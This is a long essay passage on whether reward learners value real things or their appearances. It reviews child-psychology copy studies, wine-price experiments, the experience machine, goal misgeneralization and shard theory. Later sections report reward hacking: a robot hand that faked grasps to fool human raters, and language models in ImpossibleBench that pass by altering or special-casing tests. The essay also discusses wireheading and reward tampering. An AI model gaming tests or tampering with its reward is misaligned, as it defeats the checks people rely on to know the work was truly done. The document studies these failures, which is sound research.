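On this account, the child's 0.8 estimates something like the pleasure to come. If the pouch holds water, the estimate was too high, but a dummy that tastes exactly like juice can't make it wrong. Rusanen and colleagues similarly claim that the models learners use to plan represent the learner's simplified version of the world, not the world itself. But they accept that a robot hand can pick up a leaf only if its simplified version matches the real leaf's size and position well enough. A follower of Shea could reply that if learning stabilized the behavior because of this match, the robot's states are about the leaf. The argument is therefore stronger for the number than for the state it is stored under.

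Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who defend radical enactivism, deny that simple actions involve content. They hold that a person who chases and grabs a swirling leaf directs the action at the leaf without representing it. They explain such actions as reactivations and re-enactments of earlier responses. On this view, reaching for a dummy is neither correct nor mistaken, although it can be disappointing. Rusanen and colleagues reply that Hutto and Myin treat representations only as descriptions of the world, but that reward learners also use internal states to predict the results of actions, including actions they have never tried.

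The prediction error might also seem to count against the enactivists, since it compares an expectation with an outcome, and the expectation can be too high. *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (Shea, 2012) argues that these signals represent something about other representations. An enactivist could answer that a thermostat also compares two quantities, and we don't need to credit it with beliefs. That answer works less well for the mice that responded differently to the same odor depending on what they could infer from earlier rewards.

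In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) separates the reward signal from what a value is about. He starts from two requirements on reward that seem to conflict. Reward has to be simple enough for the brain to produce innately, because it corrects stored values, and it is also supposed to be what the agent is ultimately trying to get. Signals from food and sex meet the first requirement. But if they were the ultimate target, science and love would only be ways to trigger them, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that did so directly. Learned goals, such as the well-being of one's children, fit the second requirement better, but a person must already have had some other target to learn them from.

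De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity he calls basic value. He compares them to signals from the retina, which update our estimate of how far away an object is. That estimate is about the distance, not the retina. Likewise, a reward signal updates an estimate that is about basic value, not about the signal.

In his formal version, a hidden parameter $\theta$ fixes the basic value $u_\theta(s,a,s')$ of going from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$. The learner doesn't observe this value, only a signal $o$. The TD rule will still converge to the correct long-term values, under standard assumptions, if the signal is right on average:

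$$\mathbb{E}[\,o \mid s,a,s'\,] = u_\theta(s,a,s')$$

Suppose juice has a basic value of 1, and the reward signal is randomly either 0.5 or 1.5. The noise averages out, and with a small learning rate the child's stored value for juice ends up close to 1. Suppose also that a sweetened dummy has a basic value of 0.2 but always produces a signal of 1. Its stored value settles at 1, and more practice doesn't correct it. De Font-Reaulx's example is a learner whose basic value is healthy eating but whose reward signal responds to sugar.

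People can also correct their values without a new reward. In another of his examples, someone wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories, and wants it less. He compares artificially produced reward to an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its source. He also argues that basic value needn't be anything in the world, because we could fully explain the psychology of a man who pursues holiness even if nothing is holy. His account therefore makes values about more than the reward signal, but it doesn't make them about things in the world, such as juice.

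The distality problem also arises for the reward signal, which here takes the place of the retinal pattern. If the signal is right on average, an estimate of future signals and an estimate of basic value are the same number, so a TD learner's table can't show which one it is estimating. The two estimates differ only in a learner that can discover that its signal is misleading and discount it, and a plain TD learner can't do this because it has no other source of information. Even the donut example doesn't settle the question, since someone who thinks value is only expected reward could say that the calorie count made the person expect to feel worse later.

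### Values in the way a mind divides things up

Aronowitz proposes that people's values lie partly in how they divide up situations. Her main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer believes she should keep meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. Aronowitz argues that Masha still partly holds her old values, because this question affects what she eats.

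The opposing view is that a learner's divisions only reflect its rewards. An engineer who builds a robot could choose the way of dividing up the world, $c$, that scores highest on

$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c)$$

where $U(\pi_c)$ is the expected value of acting on the plan $\pi_c$ made with those divisions and $C(c)$ is the cost of using them. For example, a robot that trims a hedge maze needs to represent the height of the hedges, and one that only walks through the maze does not. Here the divisions follow from the rewards and add nothing to them. The same is true of Jodogne and Piater's program, which separated images only when doing so helped to explain its prediction errors.

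Aronowitz argues that people's divisions also come from other sources, including language, culture and earlier commitments, and don't always change when a person's values do. In one experiment she cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely to mark a new event when someone changed direction, which is where French tends to use a new verb. This is evidence that divisions have sources besides current rewards, but it doesn't show that the divisions are values.

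Her argument for that step relies partly on two more imagined people. Hamza always picks the option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares only single and double panes, although he knows a visible coating matters more for birds' safety. People would usually say that he cares about birds but plans badly. Aronowitz argues that if he consistently overlooks the distinctions that matter to birds, he is ambivalent about them. Zaid doesn't care about birds at first, but he picks up his brother's bird-related distinctions by planning things with him. She thinks this gives him some reason to start caring, though she isn't sure readers will share the intuition.

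Similarly, the child may go on distinguishing the grandfather's watch from the copy because of family stories, even after TD learning has made their values converge. For Aronowitz, this distinction could itself be part of how the child values the original. One might object that distinguishing things need not involve valuing them, since a customs officer distinguishes real handbags from fake ones without wanting either. Aronowitz's account also leaves open whether the child's category is about the watch the grandfather wore or, say, the watch in the left-hand drawer.

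### What observations could help decide

Millikan and Neander can agree about what the frog does and what its eyes respond to, so more facts about frogs won't settle their dispute. They disagree about which of these facts determines content, and partly about the purpose of talking about content. Neander wants descriptions that are useful to scientists who study vision, while Carolyn Price, who defends a theory like Millikan's, wants descriptions that make sense of the animal's behavior.

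Observing a particular learner can help show whether it values an object or the object's look. Suppose a child watches someone pour the juice from a pouch into a plain cup of a kind the child has never drunk from. If the child wants the cup at once and ignores the empty pouch, its value was attached to the juice. If it reaches for the pouch and wants the cup only after several sips, its value was attached to the pouch's look. The first choice matters most, because after enough sips either learner would choose the cup.

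How a learner responds to discovering a fake also matters. If it values foil pouches themselves, one dummy should make it value all of them a little less. If it values juice, it may treat the dummy as an error and start checking the other pouches. A learner could also check because checking has been rewarded before, so the strongest evidence for valuing juice would come from a child who starts checking without ever having gained anything by it.

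De Font-Reaulx's account suggests a test with artificial reward. Researchers could tell people that a snack tastes so good because of a harmless additive, not the food itself. If people then wanted the snack less, although it tasted the same and they expected no bad effects, this would be some evidence that their values are about more than the reward signal.

No test of the two children in the Twin Earth towns could show that their internal states are about different drinks. An investigator would have to visit the factories that filled the pouches.

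## What do people and trained agents choose when the look and the thing come apart?

People can know that something is a copy without seeing any difference if someone tells them. Psychologists use this to test whether people value a thing for its look or for what they believe it is. They describe two items as identical, say which is the original, and record which one people choose or how much they think each is worth. Researchers who study trained agents have more control because they build the agent's whole world. They can make two things occur together throughout training, separate them afterwards, and see which one the agent pursues.

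### Copies of a loved toy

*Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (Hood and Bloom, 2008) studied children who slept with a special blanket or soft toy. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, children aged 3 to 6 saw a scientific-looking machine that seemed to copy any object. It was a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen supplied the replicas.

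The children were less willing to accept a copy of the special object than a copy of a favorite toy. A quarter refused to let the special object into the machine at all, and most of the others wanted the original back. Jarrett (2013), in *The psychology of stuff and things*, reports that four refused, which suggests a group of only about sixteen. One of the researchers told him that the most common response to the idea of taking a copy was horror, and that a few children agreed and then burst into tears. These children made their choices believing they were really about to lose something.

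However, a child who refuses a copy may doubt that it is perfect. Parents know that children are sensitive to small differences in these objects. *Children, Object Value, and Persuasion* (Gelman and Echelbarger, 2019) mentions a parenting website that recommends buying an identical spare and swapping the two regularly so that they smell and feel the same. Small differences matter more in a blanket the child sleeps with than in other toys, so the comparison with a favorite toy doesn't fully answer this objection.

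Hood and Bloom's second experiment avoids the problem because the children had no history with the object. Six-year-olds saw a metal goblet and a copy of it. When the researchers said that the goblet was special because it was silver, the children valued the copy just as much. When they said that it had once belonged to the Queen, the children valued the original more. A copy can also be silver, but it has never belonged to the Queen, so the children's valuations depended on the goblet's history, which they knew only from what the researchers said. They gave up nothing by answering, though, so this is weaker evidence of what they wanted than the tears over the blankets.

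The two experiments show that a child can value an object as the one with a particular past, so learning of a swap would matter to the child even if the blanket felt the same. Neither experiment shows that value depends on an object's actual history. If the accomplice had secretly exchanged a blanket for a perfect copy, the child would presumably have taken the copy home and loved it. The website's advice relies on the child not noticing that there are two blankets.

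### Being told which one is yours

Children also tend to prefer one of several identical objects after being told it is theirs. *Exploring the Influence of Object Similarity and Desirability on Children's Ownership Identification* (Hartley and Bird, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which a researcher showed children three identical toys, such as toy taxis, and told them that one was theirs and another was the researcher's. Three-year-olds could later identify both toys at rates above chance, and they said they liked their own best more often than chance would predict. Two-year-olds showed the same preference but couldn't reliably identify either toy, so the preference may not require a clear idea of ownership.

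Hartley and Bird repeated the task with 20 autistic children and 20 typically developing children with similar vocabularies. The researcher gathered the three toys and laid them in a row before asking any questions, so a child had to keep track of the right one. When the toys were identical, the typically developing children identified both their own and the researcher's above chance. The autistic children did so only for their own.

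Hartley's earlier studies suggest that children can know an object's history without valuing the object more because of it. In one, each child received a randomly chosen toy and could trade it for another. Typically developing children rarely traded, while autistic children often exchanged the toy for one they liked more. In another study, typically developing children valued objects with famous owners, such as SpongeBob's spatula, more than similar objects with ordinary owners. Autistic children did not, although the two groups were equally sensitive to whether an object was new or rare.

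### Artworks, sweaters and moon rocks

Adults give similar answers when asked about originals and perfect copies. Newman and Bloom (2012), in *Art and authenticity*, ran five experiments with imaginary cases in which somebody duplicates an original object. They varied the kind of object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture, and how the original and the copy were made. They tested whether people prize original art for the creative act that produced it or for the artist's physical contact with it. According to The Psychologist's summary, both contribute. A copy lacks both, however closely it resembles the original.

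Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014), in *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, tested whether this varies between cultures. They asked 241 adults, recruited online in the United States and India, to imagine a machine that makes exact copies. Each person considered one object: a painting by a famous artist, a sweater that had belonged to President Kennedy, a dinosaur bone or a moon rock. Participants rated the original and the copy for monetary value, for how much they would like to own it, and for whether it belonged in a museum. The table gives the average of the three ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

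| Object | US: original | US: copy | India: original | India: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 76 | 39 | 70 | 57 |
| Kennedy's sweater | 79 | 29 | 60 | 49 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 | 44 | 73 | 45 |
| Moon rock | 80 | 49 | 76 | 44 |

Americans valued every original much more than its copy, with effect sizes (correlation r) between 0.6 and 0.8. Indians did too for the bone (0.6) and the moon rock (0.7). The difference was smaller for the painting (0.5) and not statistically significant for the sweater. Gjersoe and colleagues conclude that cultures differ in how much they value a link to a particular person, not in how much they value authenticity in general.

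They repeated the study with 609 new participants. They replaced Kennedy with the participant's favorite living celebrity, in case Indian participants did not know or care about Kennedy, and priced every original at $10,000. This time the Indian participants valued the original sweater more than the copy, but this difference was again larger among Americans, for both the painting and the sweater. The cultural difference was modest, with effect sizes of 0.2 and 0.3.

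These ratings don't fully separate what people want from what they think others would pay. The researchers told participants the original's market value, and the larger study asked only about money. Someone with no interest in celebrities could correctly guess that a famous person's sweater would sell for more than a copy.

Actual purchases are better evidence. Jarrett reports that a buyer paid $48,875 for President Kennedy's tape measure at a 1996 auction. Its value must have depended on its recorded history, because an ordinary tape measure would measure just as well. But we can't tell from the price what the buyer valued, since collectors may hope to resell.

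### When belief changes the experience

Under TD learning, the grandfather's watch and its copy would keep different values only if the reward depended on what the child believed. Experiments with food and wine suggest that reward sometimes does depend on belief.

Gelman and Echelbarger describe a study in which children received two identical foods, one of which someone appeared to have sneezed on or licked. Three- and four-year-olds treated the foods alike. Given 30 seconds with each food, five- and six-year-olds ate much more of the clean one and rated it much yummier. The amount they ate is stronger evidence than the ratings because it records what they did. But the children may have been avoiding germs, which is a reason to prefer the clean food even if both taste the same.

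In the best-known wine study, by Hilke Plassmann and colleagues (2008, described in *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain*), participants in a brain scanner sipped wines and rated how pleasant they were. They did not know that some of the wines were identical and differed only in the stated price. Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues, including Plassmann, repeated the task with 30 people in *How context alters value* (2017). On each trial, participants saw a price, received 1.25 milliliters of wine through a tube, swallowed it and rated it. A week later, they also rated the wines without any price.

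| Condition | Average pleasantness rating |
|---|---|
| Price shown as €3 | 4.19 |
| No price shown | 5.03 |
| Price shown as €18 | 5.21 |

The higher price raised the rating of identical wine by about one point. Most of this effect came from the low price, which made the wine seem worse than it did in a blind tasting. The high price raised the rating by 0.18 points over the blind tasting, well within the margin of error. The blind tasting took place on another day, so comparisons with it are less secure than the comparison between the two prices.

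People might rate a cheap wine low because they think they should, even if it tasted fine. Schmidt and colleagues found some evidence against this. During the sip, before participants gave a rating, price changed activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, two areas involved in valuing things. This activity partly accounted for the effect of price on ratings. But these areas respond to expected as well as experienced pleasure, so the scans can't prove that a higher price made the wine taste better.

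In some trials participants had to pay for the wine and in others they drank it free, with no detectable difference in the ratings or in the effect of price. Participants did not choose between wines, though, so even the ratings from paid trials were not choices with money at stake.

If the stated price actually changes the reward, TD learning would make the belief hard to correct. Suppose a sip of the same wine gives a reward of 4.2 when the label says €3 and 5.2 when it says €18. A learner that stores a value under each label will converge to 4.2 for one and 5.2 for the other, and further sips will not change either value. In Schmidt's experiment, the effect of price did not fade significantly over the session, though a single session is a short test.

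The wine studies show that people value a wine according to how good they believe it is, which is different from valuing an object for its identity or history. People who drink the expensive-looking wine may want only a good taste, and their belief changes the taste they get, or at least the taste they report.

### Refusing a perfect simulation

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, unaware that none of it was real. He thought most people would refuse to plug in, and that this shows we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. This is like choosing between a real pouch and a perfect dummy, except that the imitation is a whole life and would be more enjoyable than the real one.

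In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's case to first-year students, and 66 of 79 (84%) preferred reality. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard had already proposed a different explanation for refusing the machine, status quo bias. If people prefer to keep the life they have, they would refuse even without caring about reality as such.

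To test this, De Brigard (2010) reversed the choice in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* He told students, in groups of 24, that they were already in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave it. When told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, only 3 of the 24 chose to leave. This shows, unsurprisingly, that people will give up reality to avoid something terrible. But when told only that their real life was nothing like the one they knew, 59% chose to stay. If people strongly preferred reality, most of this group should have left.

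Basil Smith objected that De Brigard's groups were small and that leaving the machine would also mean losing everyone you know and starting again. In a more varied sample from two countries, Smith found that 71% gave the corresponding answer to a similar case that stressed having to start life over. The result holds beyond De Brigard's students, but it may reflect attachment to familiar people rather than a general preference for the status quo.

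Weijers tried to remove the bias in steps. He asked students to judge what would be best for a stranger, who in one version had already spent half his life in an experience machine. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports that about 44% favored reality in this version, 40 percentage points lower than in Nozick's. Weijers concluded that his fairest version gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter to how well a life goes.

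He then looked at relationships in his 2018 surveys. He told 140 American adults that each machine holds one person and that the people they would meet inside are not real. He asked them to ignore any effects on others and say what would be best for themselves, and 42% said they would accept a place in the machine. For another 101 adults, he added that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, so there would be no more contact with them either way, and 68% accepted.

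This 26-point difference suggests that many who refused the first offer were attached to particular people and wouldn't accept imitations while the real ones were available. Their answers resemble those of the children with the blankets. But 32% still preferred a reality without their family and friends to a happy life with convincing copies of them. Some of these people may value reality itself, and others may have doubted that the machine would work, even though they were asked to assume it would.

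All these answers are to an imaginary offer, so nobody has had to live with their choice. Smith argued that survey participants can't put themselves in the position of someone making such a decision, though Weijers disagrees. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* also discusses the expertise objection, which holds that trained philosophers' judgments should count for more than survey participants'. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion to the possible explanations and points to Second Life, a virtual world where users find meaning and fulfillment. Its users spend real time there, so their choices have consequences that survey answers lack. But the people they meet there are real, so those choices don't show much about whether they would accept imitation friends.

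### Agents that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game with automatically generated levels, in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

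Unlike the child with a sealed dummy, the agents had all the information they needed, because the coin was in plain view. But their training did not require them to distinguish the coin from the far right, just as El Asri and Trischler's networks did not need to distinguish two dead ends that called for the same action.

A simple value learner can make the same mistake. Suppose it adds up weighted features, like the learner that valued foil and a printed apple. The end wall is large and gives a signal of 1, while the coin is small and gives a signal of 0.2. In training they always appear together, followed by a reward of 10. The TD rule changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its feature:

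$$\Delta w_i = \alpha\,\delta\,x_i$$

Both weights start at 0, so the coin's weight stays at 0.2 times the wall's until the error disappears, when the wall's weight is about 9.6 and the coin's is about 1.9. When the researchers separate the two, the wall alone has a value of 9.6, and the coin alone has a value of 0.2 × 1.9, or about 0.4. The learner heads for the wall because the wall's signal is larger, although every reward it received came from the coin.

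If a few levels have the coin elsewhere, the learner sometimes finds a wall without a reward and a coin with a reward. Over many such levels, the wall's weight falls toward 0 and the coin's rises toward 50, which gives the coin its full value of 10. Langosco and colleagues likewise found that their agents ignored the coin much less often when the coin's position was random in even a few percent of the training levels.

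Designers can't always predict which levels training needs. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way to find them automatically. Ordinary training maximizes average reward. If the coin is away from the wall in 1% of levels, an agent that always runs to the wall loses only 1% of the possible reward, so training does little to correct it. Their alternative uses regret, the difference between what an agent earns on a level and the most it could have earned there. On a level where the coin is elsewhere, an agent that runs to the wall has a regret equal to the whole reward. Training to reduce the worst regret therefore concentrates on these levels.

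They proved that goal misgeneralization can still occur when training nearly maximizes average reward, but not when it nearly minimizes the worst-case regret. In simple grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they did not always find the ideal policy. The method also can't help unless the designers' generator produces levels where the coin is away from the wall.

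### Color, shape and the signal for cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on a target that always had the same color and shape, then had them choose between an object with the right color and one with the right shape. The agents seemed to prefer color. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze and found that the agents had learned to detect the target through one color channel of the image. Similarly, the simulated creature that Schultz and colleagues described learned to value the share of its view that was blue.

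Which channel an agent used was arbitrary. When the researchers repeated the same training with different random starting numbers, the preference could change. Two agents trained the same way can therefore both collect every reward and still choose different objects when the color and shape no longer appear together.

Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the internal signals that direct a network trained to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers identified eleven channels, each a grid of numbers inside the network, that tracked where the cheese was. By editing these numbers to indicate another place, they could partly control the network, which often went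 there even though the cheese on the screen had not moved.

The agent therefore follows its internal representation of the cheese, but that doesn't settle what the representation is about. A person who hallucinated a piece of cheese would also walk toward it, and we would say that they wanted cheese and made a mistake. The person would find nothing there, though, and might then stop trusting their eyes. The researchers had finished training the network, so it could not learn from finding no cheese.

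These agents also choose with a policy, a network that turns each screen into probabilities for the possible actions. Like the actor in the Tiger problem, the policy usually learns with the help of a critic but acts without one. An agent running past a coin therefore shows us what its policy responds to, not what its stored values are attached to. The critic might value the coin correctly while the actor simply runs to the right. The wall-and-coin arithmetic shows that stored values can go wrong in the same way, but the CoinRun behavior is not direct evidence that they did.

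### When the reward comes from the look

In CoinRun, the reward was correct but the agent learned the wrong lesson from it. The reward itself can also depend on appearance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that showed better behavior. A network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the agent's reward.

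A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People watching the video could not judge depth well enough to notice, and they preferred those clips. The researchers then added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

The people wanted the hand to hold the object, but they mistook an imitation for a grasp and rewarded it. The hand received exactly the reward that the clips earned, so its learning involved no such mistake. An agent that could sense its own position and the object's might have had the information to tell a grasp from an imitation, but its reward did not depend on the difference. The case is therefore little evidence about whether learners value appearances in general. It shows that when appearance produces the reward, learning will find the easiest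 way to produce the appearance.

Programming tasks now provide a clearer test, because designers can make apparent success conflict with actual success. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the automatic tests in existing programming tasks so that they conflict with the written instructions. A language model can then pass only by taking a shortcut, such as writing code for one particular test or changing the test, so the share of tasks passed is counted as the cheating rate. Leading models cheated often, and how often depended heavily on the wording of the instructions and the models' access to the tests.

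A language model that passes such a test may have learned to value passing tests, or it may have misunderstood which of two conflicting demands the user cared about. The effect of clearer instructions fits the second explanation for at least some of the cheating, but it also fits a model that learned to follow strict wording.

### Using what somebody says

The CoinRun agents, the maze agent and the robot hand could not be told anything about an object. Suppose a red flag appeared on a CoinRun agent's screen whenever the coin was a fake. To the agent, the flag would be one more feature, like the seam on a dummy pouch. The agent would value the first flagged coin as much as any other, and would learn to value flagged coins less only through practice in which they gave less reward than real ones.

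The six-year-olds with the goblet needed no such practice. They had never been rewarded differently for a royal goblet and a copy, yet one sentence from the researchers changed what they thought the goblet was worth. The sentence had this effect because they already understood ownership, had some idea who the Queen was, and knew that a copy has a different past. Learning, and perhaps some inborn dispositions, let them connect the new fact to things they already cared about.

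Using a statement also takes memory. The child who hears "this one is yours" has to keep track of that toy as the researcher moves it among identical ones. A policy with memory could also track the toy, but it would still need a reason to prefer one toy over another.

A language model can read a statement and refer back to it while it works. *ImpossibleBench* shows that what people write can change how such a model treats two kinds of success, passing the tests and doing the right thing. But when a program passes the tests and does the wrong thing, anyone can detect the fake by running it on other cases. A closer parallel to the blanket would be to give a model two identical files, tell it that one is the original, and see whether it gives anything up to keep that one.

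Even a positive result would be hard to interpret. People have written a great deal about why originals matter, and language models train on that writing. A model might keep the original file because it had learned to value it, or because it had learned what people usually do with originals. Researchers could make the second explanation less likely by inventing a kind of history that people don't normally care about and explaining to the model why it matters. They could then check whether the model still protects the right file without being reminded of the difference.

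## Does value transfer make a learner care about things outside it?

The children in Hood and Bloom's study wanted the blanket they had always slept with, but the CoinRun agents ran past the coin that had earned them every reward. Learning from reward evidently can make a learner care about the thing that brought the reward, but doesn't always. In *The shard theory of human values* (2022), Quintin Pope and Alex Turner argue that people who learn from reward normally come to care about things in the world. Critics answer that a learner that values a perfect fake as much as the real thing cares only about its own internal states.

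### The juice pouch and the fake

Pope and Turner start with a baby whose brain has an inborn reward for sugar. When the baby happens to drink juice, the reward strengthens the mental activity that led to the sip, such as reaching for a pouch right in front of it. Meanwhile, the baby is learning to predict what it will see, hear and feel, which gives it a model of its surroundings. In time, this model includes juice pouches as objects that are still there when the baby looks away. The baby can then turn around to find a pouch, or work out where one might be, and when this leads to juice, the reward strengthens that activity too.

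By this stage, the activity that reward strengthens uses the concept of a juice pouch. Pope and Turner call the result a shard, a set of learned influences on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. The juice shard favors plans that the baby's world model predicts will lead to juice. Pope and Turner conclude that the baby's value attaches to its model of reality and not merely to a model of its own future perceptions.

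The same learning rule gives a real juice pouch and a convincing enough fake the same value. The critic concludes that the baby never cared about juice, only about an internal state that juice usually causes.

Turner has corrected part of the juice account. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* originally described reward as strengthening the computations that came before it, but he later withdrew this as a general claim about policy-gradient learning, where reward makes certain actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The TD rule likewise raises the value of a whole internal state. If that state includes the glint of foil, the mother's voice and the thought of juice, the rule does not single out the thought of juice.

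In Pope and Turner's account, the baby gets the concept of a juice pouch by learning to predict, not from reward. *Shard Theory*, an essay that compares their account with research on human learning, points out that conditioning can make a child reach for a juice box without the child forming a concept of it. Children also form many concepts without conditioning, and most of the concepts behind people's long-term plans probably come from what others have told or shown them. So value transfer can attach value to the concept of juice only if the child has already learned that concept some other way.

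The last step of the account is the most doubtful. A model that predicts what the baby will sense has to represent both the juice in the pouch and the sweetness that will follow. If value attaches to something in this model, it could attach to either, so Pope and Turner need a further reason to think it attaches to the juice.

The objection's last step also fails, because even a learner that wanted only real juice would value two pouches equally if it couldn't tell them apart. Their shared value therefore doesn't show what the learner cares about. The objection also considers only a learner that already has the fake in front of it. A learner that plans may know in advance that an action would make it see juice that isn't there, and whether this deters it is much better evidence of what it cares about.

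### Three ways of caring about juice

When we say that a child cares about juice, we may mean that the child pursues juice even when circumstances change, that it judges its plans by whether they will lead to juice, not by whether it will see or taste something like juice, or that it would still value juice if juice stopped being rewarding. A learner can do one of these without the others, and TD learning by itself does little to produce any of them.

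The first case is a change in circumstances. Suppose the look of a pouch has a stored value of 1, and the child watches its grandmother put one in a fridge it has never seen. If the child's internal state is only its latest observation, the closed fridge has a value of 0. When the door shuts, the prediction error is 0 − 1 = −1, and at a learning rate of 0.1 the value of the pouch's look drops to 0.9. The fridge gains no value because the update applies to the state before it. A child with a model of where things are would now go straight to the fridge, but the TD learner has learned only that the sight of a pouch predicts slightly less reward.

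TD learning can transfer value better when the learner has a better internal state. In Blanco-Pozo's mice, which had practiced for thousands of trials, a reward at one port also changed the value of the other. How far a learner pursues juice in new places depends on what its internal state represents, and the TD rule only assigns values to those states.

Suppose the child keeps getting juice but loses its inborn reward for sugar. Each sip produces a negative error, so the value of a sip falls toward 0, as the value of the seamed dummies did. Psychologists call this loss of a learned response extinction. The values of the cupboard, the pouch and the straw then fall too, because they depended on the value of the sip. In TD learning, juice keeps its value only while it continues to bring reward.

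A child who never encounters another pouch would keep the stored value of 1 indefinitely, because TD learning corrects a state's value only when the learner visits that state. A network likewise keeps its learned values after training ends. But the child's value persists because the child has had no new experience with juice, and a single box of unrewarding juice would start to lower it.

A learner that can foresee changes in its own values can protect its current ones. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner gives the example of an AI that training has rewarded for putting trash away and that could press its own reward button. If the AI foresees that pressing the button would teach it to care about the button and stop putting trash away, its present values give it a reason not to press. Similarly, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Bill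 Hibbard explains that he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he can foresee that he would no longer value his health or his wife. TD learning alone can't produce this restraint because it has no way to represent a future in which its own values have changed.

### Fetching juice or putting on goggles

Suppose a child can fetch juice from the kitchen, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 0.3 units of effort, or put on goggles that show a convincing picture of juice, which takes 0.05. Juice is worth 1 to the child on the same scale. If the child judges plans by what it will see, fetching scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and the goggles score 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. If it judges them by whether there will be juice, a latent variable in its model that it must infer, fetching still scores 0.6, but the goggles score 0 − 0.05 = −0.05.

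A child could also judge plans by what it will believe afterwards. Ordinary goggles would then score at most −0.05, because the child will remember putting them on. But suppose a pill, with a further penalty of 0.05, would make it forget the goggles.

| Plan | Judged by what the child will see | Judged by what it will believe | Judged by whether there will be juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the juice | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
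| Goggles | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Goggles and forgetting pill | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

Fetching beats both tricks only in the last column, which requires the child to judge the imagined future by what it believes now. Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment theory, describes this design in *Stable Pointers to Value II*. Standard reinforcement learners predict the reward they will receive, which gives them an incentive to tamper with whatever supplies it. An "observation-utility" agent instead evaluates the predicted future with its current utility function, the rule that scores each outcome, so it gains nothing by tampering with what that function will output later.

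A critic could also ask how the child's goal can distinguish between the countless arrangements of the world that would leave the child's model in exactly the same state, when many of them contain no juice. The goal can distinguish taking the pill from getting juice because, although both futures end in the same belief, the child's present model predicts juice in only one of them. An undetectable fake is different. The present model makes the same prediction for both pouches, so no way of scoring plans can separate them.

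Models also differ in what counts as the same thing. Suppose a dying friend could continue as a robot copy that nobody could tell from the original. Some people's models would contain one friend who had survived, and other people's would contain a dead friend and a substitute. Both groups could base their choice on what happens to the friend, not on how the friend will seem to them, and still choose differently.

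People may also care partly about the experience and partly about the thing. Suppose a child gives a weight $w$ to seeing juice and $1 - w$ to there being juice. Fetching still scores 0.6, since success provides both, and the goggles score $w - 0.05$. The child prefers the goggles only if $w$ is above 0.65, so it could value the sight of juice a good deal and still fetch the real thing.

Turner makes a related concession in a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza alone over pizza that gave them no pleasure, unless they were very hungry. He treats this as a sign that people are usually weakly motivated by experience. But if he is right about what they would choose, then on the simple sum above, pleasure makes up more than half of what they want from pizza, although the same need not be true of what they want from their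 dogs or their children.

### What a TD learner does with the goggles

A plain TD learner never compares these plans in advance, and it has no learned value for the goggles until it has tried them. Suppose it puts them on by accident, and its internal state doesn't record whether it is wearing them. The picture of juice and a real pouch then share one value, $v$. The goggles lead to the shared state every time and fetching leads to it 90% of the time, so the goggles are worth $v - 0.05$ and fetching is worth $0.9v - 0.3$. The goggles are worth more for any positive $v$.

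Each session with the goggles lowers $v$ because no juice follows. Fetching is no longer worth the effort once $v$ falls below a third, and using the goggles is no longer worth it below 0.05. The learner ends up doing neither, although the juice in the kitchen is as good as before.

A learner that remembers putting the goggles on avoids this. It stores a separate value for the picture, which falls to 0, and it ends up with −0.05 for the goggles and 0.6 for fetching. These values match those of a child who cares about juice, but the learner reached them only because juice triggers its sugar reward and the picture doesn't, so the reward it expected after seeing the picture never came. If the goggles also stimulated the reward directly, their value would settle at 0.95.

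Rats have faced a choice like this. *Shard Theory* recounts that a researcher named Milner, while studying one part of the rat brain, put an electrode in the wrong place in one animal. When rats with electrodes there were given a lever that switched on the current, they pressed it to exhaustion and ignored food and water even when close to death. TD learning would produce this behavior if the current acts as a reward, because the lever then delivers reward more reliably than food does.

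### The delusion box

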